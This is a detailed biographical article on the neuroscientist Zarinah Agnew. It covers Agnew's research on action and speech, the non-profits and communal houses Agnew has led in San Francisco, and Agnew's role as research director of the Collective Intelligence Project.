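# Zarinah Agnew: from neuroscience research to the Collective Intelligence Project

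## Agnew's career and the organisations in it

Zarinah Agnew is a neuroscientist and the research director of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that gathers ordinary people's views on AI and tries to give those views influence over how AI is built and governed. Agnew trained in London, where they studied how the brain controls movement and speech, and continued that research in San Francisco. There they also helped build communal houses, ran social experiments outside the laboratory and became president of two small non-profits. They lecture on collective behaviour at a college in London.

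Most public evidence about this career comes from short biographies on the websites of organisations Agnew has worked with. These biographies are rarely dated, and staff and speakers often write their own. But American charities must file annual tax returns that name their officers, so the non-profit posts are much easier to date than the academic ones.

### Neuroscience in London and San Francisco

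Agnew received a PhD from Imperial College London in 2009 with the thesis *Action execution, action perception and 'mirror' neurones*. Mirror neurones are nerve cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform the same action. Imperial lists the thesis among those for which the University of London awarded the degree, because Imperial had been a college of that university until 2007.

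Agnew then did postdoctoral work at University College London (UCL) and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Neurotree is an online family tree of researchers and their supervisors. Its entry *Zarinah Agnew, Ph.D* lists Sophie Scott as Agnew's mentor at UCL, and John Houde and Srikantan Nagarajan as mentors at UCSF. Registered users can add mentors, so the entry is not strong evidence by itself. But the publication list supports the UCSF part well, because Agnew published with Nagarajan in 2017 and with Houde in 2019, both times on speech in people whose cerebellum has degenerated.

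Neurotree has no dates for either post, but *Zarinah Agnew*, from Guerilla Science, a group that puts on science events for the public, gives an approximate date for UCL. It places Agnew at UCL's Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience, working on speech production and on how hearing and movement interact. It also lists events where Agnew dissected brains made of jelly, at Borough Market and at festivals in 2010, and a 2011 banquet, during a Wellcome Trust season on dirt, where they talked about "the dirty bits of the brain". So Agnew was probably at UCL soon after the doctorate, and was already taking neuroscience to audiences outside the university.

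Agnew's years at UCSF are harder to date. A profile headed *Zarinah Karim Agnew* on Loop, the publisher Frontiers' network for researchers, lists UCSF as the main affiliation and UCL as another, without dates. Papers with Agnew's name on them appeared until 2019, but journals often publish results years after the experiments, when a researcher may already have left. It is safe to say only that the move to San Francisco came after the UCL post and that Agnew's academic publishing overlapped with the non-profit work, which began no later than 2015.

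### The Social Science Observatory and "Irrational Labs"

CIP's biography of Agnew calls them a former president of "Irrational Labs & the Social Science Observatory". It is almost certainly a mistake to read this as two organisations, the first being the consulting firm Irrational Labs, though a reader probably would.

The firm is a behavioural product design company, which uses findings about how people make decisions to help clients design products. Kristen Berman founded it in 2013, according to Irrational Labs' *our team* page. Agnew led a separate body, a charity called Irrational Labs Corporation. Cause IQ's *Social Science Observatory*, an entry in a directory of American non-profits, lists "Irrational Labs Corporation" as another name for the Observatory. Civic Intelligence's *Irrational Labs Corp*, a page on a website that republishes charity filings, uses the old name as its heading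 but reproduces a return filed by the Social Science Observatory under the same tax number. The two presidencies in CIP's biography are therefore one presidency of one legal body that changed its name.

The charity and the company had people in common. Berman was the charity's secretary until December 2014 and its acting executive director in 2017 and 2018. According to Cause IQ, the Observatory partners with Irrational Labs on work in the health sector. These links do not show that Agnew was president of the company.

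The tax returns collected in *Social Science Observatory*, from the American news organisation ProPublica, list the behavioural economist Dan Ariely as president until 14 September 2015 and Agnew from the following day. Agnew was still president in the return for 2024, which they signed on 26 November 2025.

The Observatory's charity had filed returns since 2013, with Ariely as president and Berman as secretary, so Agnew took over an existing corporation rather than founding one. Agnew may well have started the programme of everyday social experiments now associated with the Observatory's name, but the filings do not settle this because they do not date the name change.

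Agnew's duties as president are less clear than their dates in the post. They were unpaid until 2018, and in 2017 and 2018 Berman was the charity's paid acting executive director. An executive director normally runs an organisation from day to day, so Agnew's role in those years was perhaps closer to that of a board chair. The charity was fairly large then, with annual revenue between $409,000 and $497,000 from 2015 to 2018. Revenue then fell to $26,013 in 2020. From that year on Agnew was the only paid officer, and by 2024, when revenue was $55,751, they were working 20 hours a week and keeping the books.

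The descriptions of the work do not match either. The charity states in its returns that its purpose is to spread the insights of behavioural economics through teaching material, an annual conference for the leaders of young companies, and consulting. The biographies instead describe an organisation that studies "social science in the wild". The returns may be out of date on this point. Cause IQ reproduces an older version of the text in which "Irrational labs" helps organisations in health, finance, education or energy, and the 2024 return has the same sentence with the Observatory's name instead. It looks as though somebody changed only the name. If so, the returns are good evidence of who held office, but they don't reliably show how Agnew spent their time.

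### District Commons and other community organisations

Agnew is also president of District Commons, a San Francisco charity formerly called La Choza del Mundo. A later section covers its part in communal housing. Agnew joined its board after becoming president of the Observatory. The tax returns in ProPublica's *District Commons Inc* list them as a board member every year from 2017 to 2022 and as president for 2023. Civic Intelligence's *La Choza Del Mundo Inc* reproduces the 2024 return, which Agnew signed as president on 14 November 2025. The post is unpaid and, according to the return, takes five hours a week.

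District Commons, like the Observatory, had shrunk by the time Agnew became its leading officer. It took in $806,162 in 2019, about 90% of it from service fees, and $44,218 in 2024, nearly all of it from donations. It used the 2024 money to run a public reading room in San Francisco, support projects with formerly incarcerated people and projects on preventing sexual violence, and help organise a conference on community living.

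Agnew has been involved in several other groups of this kind, for which fewer dates are available. In *Zarinah Agnew*, an undated profile for the magazine *The New Modality*, the magazine's editor, Lydia Laurenson, calls Agnew "instrumental" in creating Haight Street Commons. This is a network of co-living houses in the San Francisco Bay Area, where unrelated adults choose to share a house, its costs and its upkeep. At the time of the profile, Agnew was putting much of their effort into Sigil, a planned community in which half the residents would be people who had been in prison. Agnew also runs a related non-profit, Alternative Justices, according to their biography at the London college. It works on ways for communities to prevent and respond to harm without relying on prisons.

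### The Aspen group and the London college

CIP also calls Agnew a former "Aspen Foresight Fellow". The Aspen Institute is an American non-profit that convenes leaders and runs policy programmes, and Aspen Digital is its technology arm. On its page *Dr. Zarinah Agnew*, Aspen Digital describes Agnew as a "member", rather than a fellow, of a Foresight Group run with the software company Autodesk. The group helps leaders imagine what the world may face over the next 20 years. The page is undated, but it lists Agnew as president of the Social Science Observatory, so it dates from after September 2015.

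This group is unrelated to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging science and technology, despite the similar names. Agnew's link with the institute is a recorded talk, "Experimental Social Science", at its 2019 Vision Weekend.

The London College of Political Technology is the formal name of Newspeak House, an independent residential college in Bethnal Green, founded in 2015. It runs a one-year course for people working where technology meets politics and public services, and more than 80 people have completed it. Newspeak House's *Faculty* page lists Agnew as Lecturer in Collective Behaviour but gives no starting date.

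Newspeak House's notice for one of Agnew's lectures there, *The Science of Collectivity*, gives the fullest outline among these biographical sources of what Agnew means by studying groups. The lecture starts with the individual brain and considers what else a group needs to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. It covers how simple interactions between individuals can produce complex behaviour in a crowd or a social movement, and when groups do better than individuals or fall into groupthink. It then treats rituals, institutions and digital platforms as extensions of a group's ability to think. That last topic is close to CIP's work, and the notice introduces Agnew as CIP's director of research.

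### The Collective Intelligence Project

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded CIP, whose stated mission is "to direct technological development towards the collective good". Siddarth, an executive director, had worked as a political economist in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer and had led work on AI and democracy at the UK's AI Safety Institute. Huang, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, sits on the board. CIP's best-known early project was a collaboration with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, and the project tested whether members of the public could write one. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 Americans proposed principles online and voted on one another's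 proposals, and the researchers turned those with wide support into a constitution. They then compared a model trained on it with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Agnew did not co-write the paper.

The biographies do not include the date Agnew joined CIP. CIP lists them as research director on its team page and on a separate page about them, CIP's *Research Director*, but gives no date or reason for the appointment on either. The team page describes Audrey Tang, a senior research fellow, as Taiwan's digital minister from 2016 to 2024, so CIP wrote that version in 2024 or later, but Agnew could have joined before then. Newspeak House's faculty page does not mention CIP, while its lecture notice repeats much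 of the same biography and adds the CIP post. This is weak evidence, but the most likely explanation is that Agnew was already teaching at the college when CIP appointed them.

Agnew's reasons for joining CIP are also undocumented. None of the biographies gives as the reason a steady progression in Agnew's career from single brains to small groups to whole populations, though the lecture would fit that interpretation. Agnew's work at CIP includes Global Dialogues, its repeated international surveys on AI.

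### Where the biographies disagree

The sources conflict most clearly on whether Agnew still leads the other non-profits. CIP describes the presidency of the Observatory as a past role, between Agnew's academic career and present job. Newspeak House says in the lecture notice that Agnew runs the Observatory, District Commons and Alternative Justices "on the side" while working for CIP. The Foresight Institute's *Zarinah Agnew* page also uses the present tense for the first two.

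Agnew signed both charities' tax returns as president in November 2025, so CIP's use of the past tense is wrong unless Agnew has since stepped down and CIP wrote its biography after that. CIP's wording also obscures the overlap between Agnew's academic, non-profit and AI work. They became president of the Observatory while papers from their laboratory work were still to be published, and seem to have kept the post after joining CIP.

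The organisations also leave out different parts of Agnew's career. CIP does not mention District Commons or Alternative Justices, and the Foresight Institute does not mention CIP or the London college. CIP describes Agnew's time in academia as "a 15 year career" and Newspeak House describes it as "over a decade", which are compatible. Fifteen years would fit a career that began a few years before the 2009 doctorate and ended when the last papers were coming out, but neither organisation gives a starting date.

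Several claims appear only in these biographies and probably come from Agnew's own account. They include the 15 years, the work as a "science consultant", for which CIP names no clients, the Foresight Institute's figure of around 27 peer-reviewed papers, and the claim to have "run a science hotel". The last presumably refers to the Red Victorian, the San Francisco hotel and communal house where Agnew ran social experiments. There is no particular reason to doubt these claims, but they lack the independent support that the doctorate and the two presidencies have.

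## Laboratory experiments on movement and speech

Agnew's main neuroscience papers are about how the brain processes the sights, sounds and sensations that come from a person's own movements, and how it tells them apart from those that other people cause. The early papers are on hand movements and the later ones on speech.

### Actions and mirror responses

In London, Agnew used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the increase in oxygen-rich blood flowing to nerve cells a few seconds after they become more active. Researchers compare two conditions, such as watching a hand move and watching an empty background, and look for places where the signal differs. Each point in the image covers many cells, so fMRI cannot pick out single mirror neurones, the subject of Agnew's doctoral thesis. It can only detect a "mirror response", activity in the same region when people perform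 an action and when they watch it. Two separate groups of neighbouring cells could also produce that result.

At the time, it was still uncertain whether humans had mirror neurones. Welberg (2008), in *Towards a clearer image*, discussed two new imaging studies and concluded that the question needed more research.

If the same brain regions respond to a person's own movements and to other people's, something else in the brain must distinguish between them. Agnew and Wise looked for it in *Separate areas for mirror responses and agency within the parietal operculum* (2008), comparing finger movements that people made themselves, watched, or had imposed on them by an outside force. The parietal operculum is a fold of cortex that processes touch and body position. Its outer part responded to people's own movements and to those they watched, which is a mirror response. Its inner part responded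 to watched and imposed movements, which the person had not started, so it may help to mark a movement as somebody else's doing. But imaging shows only that activity there differs between the conditions. Showing that the sense of having moved depends on this area would take other methods, such as studying people with damage to it.

The next experiment tested motor simulation theory, an explanation of what mirror responses are for. According to the theory, people automatically match any action they see to their own plan for performing it, which helps them understand and imitate it. If so, even a meaningless movement should produce a mirror response. For *Dissociating Object Directed and Non-Object Directed Action in the Human Mirror System* (2012), Agnew, Wise and Leech scanned 22 right-handed people while they grasped a pen, moved a hand in horizontal circles, or watched an experimenter do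 one of these things. The experimenter performed the actions live, within the volunteer's reach, because mirror neurones in monkeys respond better to real actions than to filmed ones.

Performing and watching the pen grasp activated overlapping areas of the parietal cortex and the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. For the circling hand, the only overlap was in an area at the back of the brain that processes visual motion. A second analysis, of finer patterns of activity within each person's brain, again found a match between doing and watching that was specific to the pen.

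This is good evidence against the idea that every observed movement automatically produces the same kind of mirror response. It is weaker evidence that the object makes the difference, because the experiment included only one action with an object and one without. People grasp pens every day and rarely draw circles in the air, and Agnew and colleagues suggested that experience might affect the response. Performing the circles also activated a smaller area of the brain than grasping the pen did, so there was less area where overlap could occur.

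### Speaking, mouthing and listening

At University College London, Agnew studied a similar question in speech. Earlier studies had found that parts of the auditory cortex respond less to a person's own voice than to other sounds. In *Articulatory movements modulate auditory responses to speech* (2013), Agnew, McGettigan and colleagues examined whether moving the mouth is enough to cause this reduction, even when a person hears someone else's voice.

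They scanned 20 native English speakers, who saw a written sentence on every trial, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks". An instruction told them which of four things to do with it:

| Condition | Mouth moves | Voice heard |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | Yes | Own |
| Mouthing | Yes | Another person's |
| Listening | No | Another person's |
| Silent reading | No | None |

Each volunteer did 30 trials of each kind. Scanner noise is a problem for experiments on hearing, so the researchers ran the scanner in bursts. Volunteers had four seconds to speak, mouth, listen or read while the scanner was quiet. After two more seconds of silence, the scanner took a three-second image, followed by another second of silence. The image could still capture the brain's response because changes in blood flow lag behind nerve activity. The delay also meant that volunteers had finished speaking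 and stopped moving their heads by the time the scanner took the image.

Mouthing is the most informative condition because participants move their mouths while hearing the same recorded voices as in the listening condition. Any difference between these two conditions should therefore come from articulating. When participants read aloud, they also hear their own voice, which reaches the ear partly through the bones of the skull.

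The main auditory region runs along the top of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. Its middle and front parts were more active during listening than during either reading aloud or mouthing. Silent mouth movements were therefore enough to reduce the response to somebody else's voice, which no study had shown before. Towards the rear, an upper area responded about equally to reading aloud and mouthing, and more to both than to listening. A lower area responded more to reading aloud than to mouthing.

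Agnew and colleagues suggested that the rear areas use sound to guide the mouth, while the front areas quieten during speech, perhaps so that speakers can still notice other people talking. This explanation for the quietening is a guess, since no task measured how well the volunteers noticed other voices.

The result was also hard to reconcile with an existing model of speech, in which the auditory response falls because the sound a speaker expects matches the sound that arrives. A person who mouths a sentence while hearing a stranger's voice should get a poor match, but the response still fell. This evidence is not conclusive. The stranger was reading the same sentence, so the sound was not wholly unexpected, and people may pay less attention to what they hear while they are mouthing. The researchers also used a more lenient statistical threshold to compare these conditions with one another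 than to compare each with silent reading.

Most people speak less fluently when they hear their own voice after a short delay, but some cope much better than others. The same four researchers later studied this in *Group and individual variability in speech production networks during delayed auditory feedback* (Agnew, McGettigan and colleagues, 2018), scanning people as they spoke under delays of 50 and 200 milliseconds. How normal a person sounded under the longer delay was associated with activity in the lower part of the cortex that controls movement and processes touch.

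An association like this doesn't show whether the activity helps people cope or results from their coping. A later imaging study of 31 people, *Individual differences in speech monitoring*, also found that a delay slowed everyone's speech, but by very different amounts. According to *The effects of delayed auditory feedback* (Bohland, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026), researchers still disagree about why delays disrupt speech.

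### Shifted vowels and the cerebellum

The San Francisco studies also altered how people heard their own speech, but their aim was to find out what the cerebellum does. This structure at the back of the brain helps coordinate movement. People whose cerebellum degenerates develop ataxia, a loss of coordination, and often pronounce vowels and consonants imprecisely.

The cerebellum might matter for speech in two ways, through feedforward control and through feedback control. Feedforward control guides a movement with a plan made in advance, which the brain updates from past errors. Feedback control corrects a movement as it happens, using what the person hears, sees or feels. Fast speech has to rely mainly on feedforward control, because a syllable is often over before the speaker can react to its sound.

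In *Impaired Feedforward Control and Enhanced Feedback Control of Speech in Patients with Cerebellar Degeneration* (2017), Parrell, Agnew and colleagues tested both kinds of control in 19 patients and 14 people of similar age without the condition. Participants read words into a microphone and heard themselves through headphones. Before the sound reached the headphones, a computer altered its first formant, the lowest frequency at which the throat and mouth resonate, which helps to distinguish one vowel from another. Lowering it by 150 Hz made "head" sound like "hid". The processing took about 12 milliseconds, a delay too short for anyone to notice.

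In the first experiment, the shift stayed the same from trial to trial. Someone who says "head" and keeps hearing "hid" will usually begin to raise the first formant, mostly without realising it. The researchers measured the formant between 50 and 100 milliseconds into the vowel. Speakers need around 150 milliseconds to react to what they hear, so a change this early must come from an updated plan.

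The table gives the average rise in the first formant, in Hz, compared with normal speech:

| Stage of the experiment | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the shift | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| End of the shift | 13.9 | 34.7 |
| Just after the shift ended | 2.8 | 22.9 |

Both groups started out similarly, but only the controls went on adapting. By the end, the controls were cancelling about 23% of the shift and the patients 9%. The controls also kept some of the change after they heard their voices normally again, which suggests that they had altered their plan for the vowel. The patients' deficit was the same whether the researchers introduced the shift suddenly or in steps of 5 Hz.

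In the second experiment, the shift went up or down at random and was absent on many trials, so speakers could correct the vowel only after hearing it. They therefore had to hold each word for at least 400 milliseconds. Both groups began correcting after about 150 milliseconds and did so on about 71% of the shifted trials, but the patients' corrections were larger. Because of a programming error, some participants heard fewer shifts than planned, but they did not respond differently from the rest.

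The evidence from the second experiment is weaker than that from the first. The group difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but when both directions of shift were combined, it was reliable only between 275 and 320 milliseconds into the vowel. One proposed explanation was that patients rely more on hearing to make up for poor planning. If so, the patients who adapted least might be expected to correct most, but adaptation and correction were almost uncorrelated among patients (r = −0.02). With 19 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

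The experiment behind the first result measured how well people update a plan. Parrell and colleagues acknowledged that it did not directly show that carrying out an existing plan is impaired, but they argued that it probably is, because a person who cannot learn from errors will end up with inaccurate plans.

The paper's statement of contributions lists Agnew only as one of the five people who designed the research. Parrell alone ran the experiments and analysed the data, and all the authors except Agnew wrote the paper.

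Agnew also co-wrote a follow-up on pitch with seven others, *Abnormally increased vocal responses to pitch feedback perturbations in patients with cerebellar degeneration* (Houde, Gill and colleagues, 2019). In the experiment, 16 patients and 11 controls held an "ah" for about 2.4 seconds. At an unpredictable moment, the computer raised or lowered the pitch of the voice in their headphones by a semitone (100 cents) for 400 milliseconds. The patients' average correction peaked at 39.6 cents and the controls' at 20.3, a much clearer difference than the one for vowels.

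Many participants in this study did not have a thorough hearing test, and the researchers had to discard about half of the patients' trials, compared with about a fifth of the controls'. The list of diagnoses is also nearly identical to that in the 2017 paper, so some of the same patients may have taken part in both studies. The patients' average ages, 50 and about 61, suggest that the two groups were not identical, but the second study may not be a fully independent check on the first.

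### Later tests of the cerebellar findings

The finding about feedforward control has held up well. Wang and Max (2026), in *Disorders of the Basal Ganglia and Cerebellum*, reviewed eight studies that altered how people with cerebellar degeneration heard their own speech. All four that tested adaptation found that patients adapted less or not at all. In one of them, *Speakers with cerebellar ataxia do not adapt duration of speech segments*, the computer lengthened a vowel instead of changing its formants. Controls gradually shortened their vowels to compensate, but the 34 patients did not.

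The larger feedback corrections are much less certain. Wang and Max describe a 2021 experiment in which Parrell and other researchers repeated the vowel test with 22 patients and 15 controls, using nearly the same procedure. The patients again adapted less, but their corrections were about the same size as the controls'. Parrell is an author of both vowel studies, the one that found larger corrections and the one that didn't.

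For pitch, three of the four studies that compared patients with controls found larger corrections in patients. One of these, *Task-dependent pitch auditory feedback control in cerebellar ataxia*, found larger corrections in sentences as well as in single held vowels. The exception is the largest of the four, *Sensorimotor adaptation of vocal pitch is severely impaired in cerebellar ataxia* (Slis and Parrell, 2025), with 43 patients and 48 controls. It found that patients did not adapt their pitch at all, but that their corrections were similar overall to those of the controls, even though the researchers tried several timings for the shift. Slis and Parrell suggested that larger corrections may be "idiosyncratic", a feature of some patients and not of the condition in general. This seems the most likely reading of the evidence so far, although the effect may be more common for pitch than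 for vowels.

Researchers have reused the data from both papers Agnew co-authored to investigate what could produce larger corrections. In *Modeling framework disentangles cerebellar mechanisms in speech feedback control*, Pongos, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran about a million simulations of a speaker, varying nine settings that each represented part of a job the cerebellum might do. They looked for the values that best reproduced each group's average response in the 2017 vowel data.

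The patients' and controls' models differed most in how noisy the simulated speaker's internal prediction was. The model combines a prediction of its own speech with the resulting sound, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. When the prediction is poor, the model relies more on the sound and makes larger corrections. Putting the controls' value for this one setting into the patients' model raised its average error from about 1.7 Hz to 8.6 Hz. No other setting mattered nearly as much, though the patients' model also had slower movements.

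Damage to prediction could therefore plausibly cause both 2017 findings. But the simulations start from the average difference between the 2017 groups, so they cannot show whether that difference would appear in new patients. *Bayesian inference of state feedback control parameters for fo perturbation responses* applied a simpler model to the 2019 pitch data. According to Wang and Max's summary, the patients' responses were consistent with relying too much on hearing relative to bodily sensation and reacting too strongly to errors.

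The results for arm movements were different. In *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had 17 people with ataxia and 18 controls follow a moving target in virtual reality while the cursor that marked their hand jittered unpredictably. Feedback and feedforward control both still worked in the people with ataxia, but more slowly. Their feedforward delay was 245 milliseconds, compared with 185 for controls, and their feedback delay was 144, compared with 123. Their corrections were also weaker than the controls'. Cao and colleagues suggested that this may be useful, because strong corrections that arrive late can make a movement unstable. The target's path was too unpredictable to learn, so the study does not contradict the evidence that patients adapt poorly. But it suggests that "impaired feedforward control"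 is too broad a description, because people may be bad at updating a plan and still be able to carry one out.

### From altered sound to everyday behaviour

Altering a speaker's voice in real time lets the researcher control exactly what error the speaker hears, and when. If the speech then changes, the alteration almost certainly caused it. Researchers cannot separate causes this way using recordings of ordinary conversation. But people rarely hear their own vowels or pitch change suddenly in daily life, so their response may not reveal much about how they normally speak.

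When people repeat a word, each vowel starts slightly away from their usual sound and then tends to move towards it. If patients with cerebellar ataxia rely more on feedback in general, they should show more of this movement. Parrell, Ivry and colleagues tested this in unaltered speech in *Intact Correction for Self-Produced Vowel Formant Variability in Individuals With Cerebellar Ataxia*. Parrell's short summary of the work, *Ben Parrell, PhD* (2021), reports that the patients' vowels were longer and more variable than the controls' but showed no extra correction. The patients' correction was also normal when loud noise stopped them from hearing themselves, so it probably does not depend mainly on hearing. The study therefore does not cleanly test how much patients listen to themselves, but it does show that large responses to an artificial error need not carry over to natural speech.

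Group averages are also a poor guide to individuals. *Preserved cerebellar functions despite structural degeneration in older adults* used a similar vowel shift on people without cerebellar disease, making "bed" sound like "bid". The 79 people in its middle age group adapted by 28.7 mels on average (a mel is a unit of perceived pitch), but the standard deviation was 38.3. With a spread that wide, some must have adapted very little or even in the wrong direction.

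None of these experiments involved conversation or depended on another person's response. Participants grasped a pen, read out words or held a vowel, usually alone with a machine. Agnew and colleagues noted in 2013 that people often have to speak while others are talking, but that most research on noisy gatherings had studied how people listen rather than how they talk. In their mouthing condition, participants heard a second voice in the scanner, but it was a recording.

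## Communal houses and experiments outside the laboratory

Outside the university, Agnew worked on projects with people who lived, ate and made decisions together. Some were mainly housing, and others were deliberate experiments. The Red Victorian hotel, at 1665 Haight Street, hosted both kinds.

### The houses and the groups that linked them

Haight Street Commons is a network of self-governing houses. According to Ruiz and You's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry*, it had more than two dozen houses in San Francisco, Berkeley and Oakland by July 2024. Members hold parties for all the houses, write guides for people who want to start a house, and share an application form that lets people looking for a room apply to any house in the network at once. Ruiz and You call Agnew the network's founder, though Agnew prefers "steward".

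The Embassy Network, to which Agnew has contributed, is a benefit corporation, a company committed to a public good as well as to profit. It serves many of the same houses. District Commons, the charity behind several of the projects, runs communal homes, and its company operated the Red Victorian. The groups overlap so much that journalists have linked the Red Victorian to all three.

Agnew's main argument for living this way is that it produces a "surplus". One person can order a week's food for ten people in about 20 minutes, and a large house has room for a library or a garden that none of its residents could afford alone. The residents can then decide together how to use the time, money and space they save. But a founder of Treehouse, one of the network's houses, where adults raise foster children together, told Ruiz and You that the residents spend many hours resolving conflicts.

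Other communal houses in the city use the same savings to help start-up founders work longer hours. Agnew, who describes the home as "a moment of everyday communism", agreed the two visions were in tension. Ruiz and You thought the whole scene was devoted to optimising life, but Agnew thought people were more interested in experimenting.

### Sigil and Template House

Sigil and Template House belong to the Second Life Project, which began with a lecture at the Red Victorian. Agnew tells the story in *The Second Life Project*, an MIT Solve prize application from about 2020. An attorney was speaking on the history of California's prisons, and some of the audience were formerly incarcerated. They told Agnew they needed a place to meet and to play Dungeons and Dragons, which had been their main escape in prison. Weekly games followed, and about a year later the group opened its first house.

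At Second Life, people who have been to prison live with people who have not. The residents run the houses, make decisions by consensus and can stay permanently. Most other housing for people leaving prison has staff and limits how long residents can stay.

The houses ban alcohol because drinking can breach a person's parole and send them back to prison. When a resident brought some in, Agnew led a meeting where everyone could speak. The group agreed that the house was not right for that person, and Agnew offered to help them find another home while they remained part of the wider community. This resembles restorative justice, in which the people affected by a harm work out together how to repair it. Alternative Justices, another District Commons project, offers this kind of help after violence and sexual assault. Agnew's measure of success was that the houses should rarely need Agnew's help,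 although this house needed it to deal with the incident.

Agnew reported that only one housemate had left in two years, at the others' request. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were few residents, they had chosen to join, and Agnew did not compare them with similar people living elsewhere. The application lists staying out of prison as a long-term goal but gives no figures for it. It also describes a founding member of the community who went back to prison after a year of freedom.

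At the time, Agnew counted about 150 people in the community, around 50 of whom had been in prison, and hoped to reach 5,000 within five years. *For Some Parolees Facing Homelessness, Communal Houses Fill the Gap*, a 2021 report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, put the number of places in the houses at a dozen, so most of the 150 cannot have lived there. Sigil, where Laurenson had described a planned half-and-half mix of people who had and had not been in prison, then had six residents, with some from each group. One had come from a halfway house that wanted his bed back after six months.

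Sigil's later history is unclear. Template House is still running, but its future is uncertain. Its residents moved in during 2019, and the former shops on its ground floor house a communal living room and a reading room. According to *Template House*, its entry in the Foundation for Intentional Community's directory, all members make decisions together, with a fallback if they can't reach consensus.

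The owners, Jessy Kate and Robbie Schingler, gave the residents seven years to buy the building. According to KQED's *A Community for Formerly Incarcerated San Franciscans Looks to Homeownership* (2026), the group needs to raise $1.4 million of the $2 million price by the end of 2026. By July it had about $63,000 in donations and a $100,000 loan, together less than an eighth of the target. If the group fails, the owners plan to put the house on the open market, and most of the five residents would probably have to leave the city.

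Agnew wants a community land trust to hold the building, which would keep it off the market permanently. The residents considered owning it jointly but decided this would be too stressful and involve too much administration. One of the first residents, Eldridge Cruse, said he was happy to leave management "to the professionals". Although the residents want to run their own home, the model depends on a charity that can manage the property for them.

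### The Red Victorian

The Red Victorian dates from 1904 and was a free crash pad for hippies in 1967. The artist Sami Sunchild bought it in 1977, painted it red and ran it as a bed and breakfast devoted to world peace until she died in 2013.

Sources disagree about who owned the building next. Currin (2020) names the Embassy Network as the owner in *A Citizen Science Dinner Party at the Social Observatory*. But about two years after Sunchild's death, Jessy Kate Schingler told the local news site Hoodline that Sunchild's foundation, the Peaceful World Foundation, had inherited the building and that a company called Red Vic LLC rented it. Schingler had reopened the hotel and had also co-founded the Embassy, one of the Embassy Network's houses, which may explain the confusion. In October 2020 the Bay Area Reporter also named the foundation as the owner, and District Commons as the owner of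 the company holding the lease. It is therefore much better supported that the foundation owned the building and leased it out, starting in July 2014.

The new operators divided the 20 rooms equally between hotel guests and residents, who paid $1,400 to $1,600 a month plus expenses. Some people on a housing website objected that this was expensive for a communal project. Schingler invited them to a meeting about the hotel's finances and how to make it cheaper.

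The hotel stopped operating in March 2020, early in the pandemic, and District Commons sought to end its lease. That August a group of queer and trans performers, the Fishbowl Collective, began putting on drag shows in the building, and some of them stayed to live there. District Commons accused them of breaking into the upstairs rooms and on 26 October filed a forcible detainer action, a lawsuit to remove people from a property. The performers denied breaking in and said they were tenants. One told the Bay Area Reporter that Agnew had written a "Shared Agreement" letting them stay from 1 August, but the newspaper had not received a copy when it published the story.

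Agnew was then co-executive director of District Commons and said publicly that any group wanting to house queer people of colour there could apply to the owners for a lease. The reports do not establish who decided to end the charity's lease or to sue.

The performers' attempt to stay failed, and a Los Angeles landlord bought the building in 2022 for $3.8 million, according to Gazetteer SF's *Resurrecting the Red Vic*. Sunchild's foundation lent her $3 million of the price. About three years later the building was still closed, and she hoped to reopen it as a boutique hotel.

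### Agnew's case against standard social science

Agnew objects that standard social science removes the context in which people normally act. A typical experiment puts one student in a plain room with a computer, so that only the variable of interest can affect the result. But people spend much of their lives with others, and they may act differently in company than they do alone in that room. Agnew's own laboratory work on speech had the same limitation.

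Agnew has a second objection, telling Currin that academic scientists observe how people behave and treat it "as if that's how humans inherently behave". Agnew would rather ask how people can behave, including under conditions that don't exist yet.

These objections call for different kinds of evidence. One house where people live without managers is enough to show that it can be done, but showing that cooperation makes people more generous requires comparing people who cooperated with similar people who did not. The communal houses provide only the first kind of evidence, and they mostly show what is possible for people who choose to live that way.

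Agnew also thinks academic incentives can make it hard to both succeed as an academic and do good science. Daniel Navon, a sociologist who studies scientists, told Currin that he often hears this complaint. Researchers compete for grants awarded by a small number of administrators and reviewers, so they often end up asking somewhat different questions from the ones they care about most. The complaint is plausible, and it explains why Agnew might want to work outside a university, but it doesn't show that the results are better there.

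Agnew has also written about what stops people from imagining other ways to live. In a 2022 essay for Beyond Return on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs, Agnew argues that society makes it almost impossible for individuals to choose ethically. People may ease the discomfort by lowering their ideals to fit the choices they have. Agnew instead suggests accepting that actions will often fall short and keeping the ideals anyway, in a passage Teq quotes in the online reading list *Recommendations Snapshot*. If Agnew is right, what people do now, and perhaps even what they say they want, will understate what they would choose with better options.

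### The dinner experiment

The Social Science Observatory tested over dinner whether cooperating on a small task makes people more generous. The Social Observatory's *The Generosity Experiment*, part of a public online lab book, describes the plan. Agnew published the method so that people without scientific training could use it.

Currin describes the dinner held on 7 February 2019 on the ground floor of the Red Victorian. The invitation called it an "experimental dinner" without explaining the term, and required exactly 16 guests. When a late cancellation left two seats empty, the organisers went out to the pavement and invited a teenage tourist and his mother.

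1. The guests sat at two tables of eight, with a screen between them. The plan was to assign tables at random, and anyone who brought a friend had to sit apart from them.
2. Over tea, they filled in a questionnaire. The plan was for it to cover their background and their attitudes to money, authority, trust and generosity.
3. Each guest received $5 in single notes. One at a time, they went into a private booth and chose how much to keep and how much to give to a good cause, which Agnew did not name.
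4. Everyone ate salad and garlic bread. At one table the food arrived already on plates, while the guests at the other received the ingredients and put their salads together as a group.
5. After the meal, each guest received another $5 and made the same choice again.
6. Over dessert, Agnew asked what they thought of the ethics of mixing a social event with an experiment, and what they would test themselves.

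This experiment is more conventional than Agnew's criticisms might suggest. It changes one thing, keeps the food and the company the same, and measures each person before and after. The setting is unusual, and so is the discussion at the end, in which researchers ask their subjects to help design the next study.

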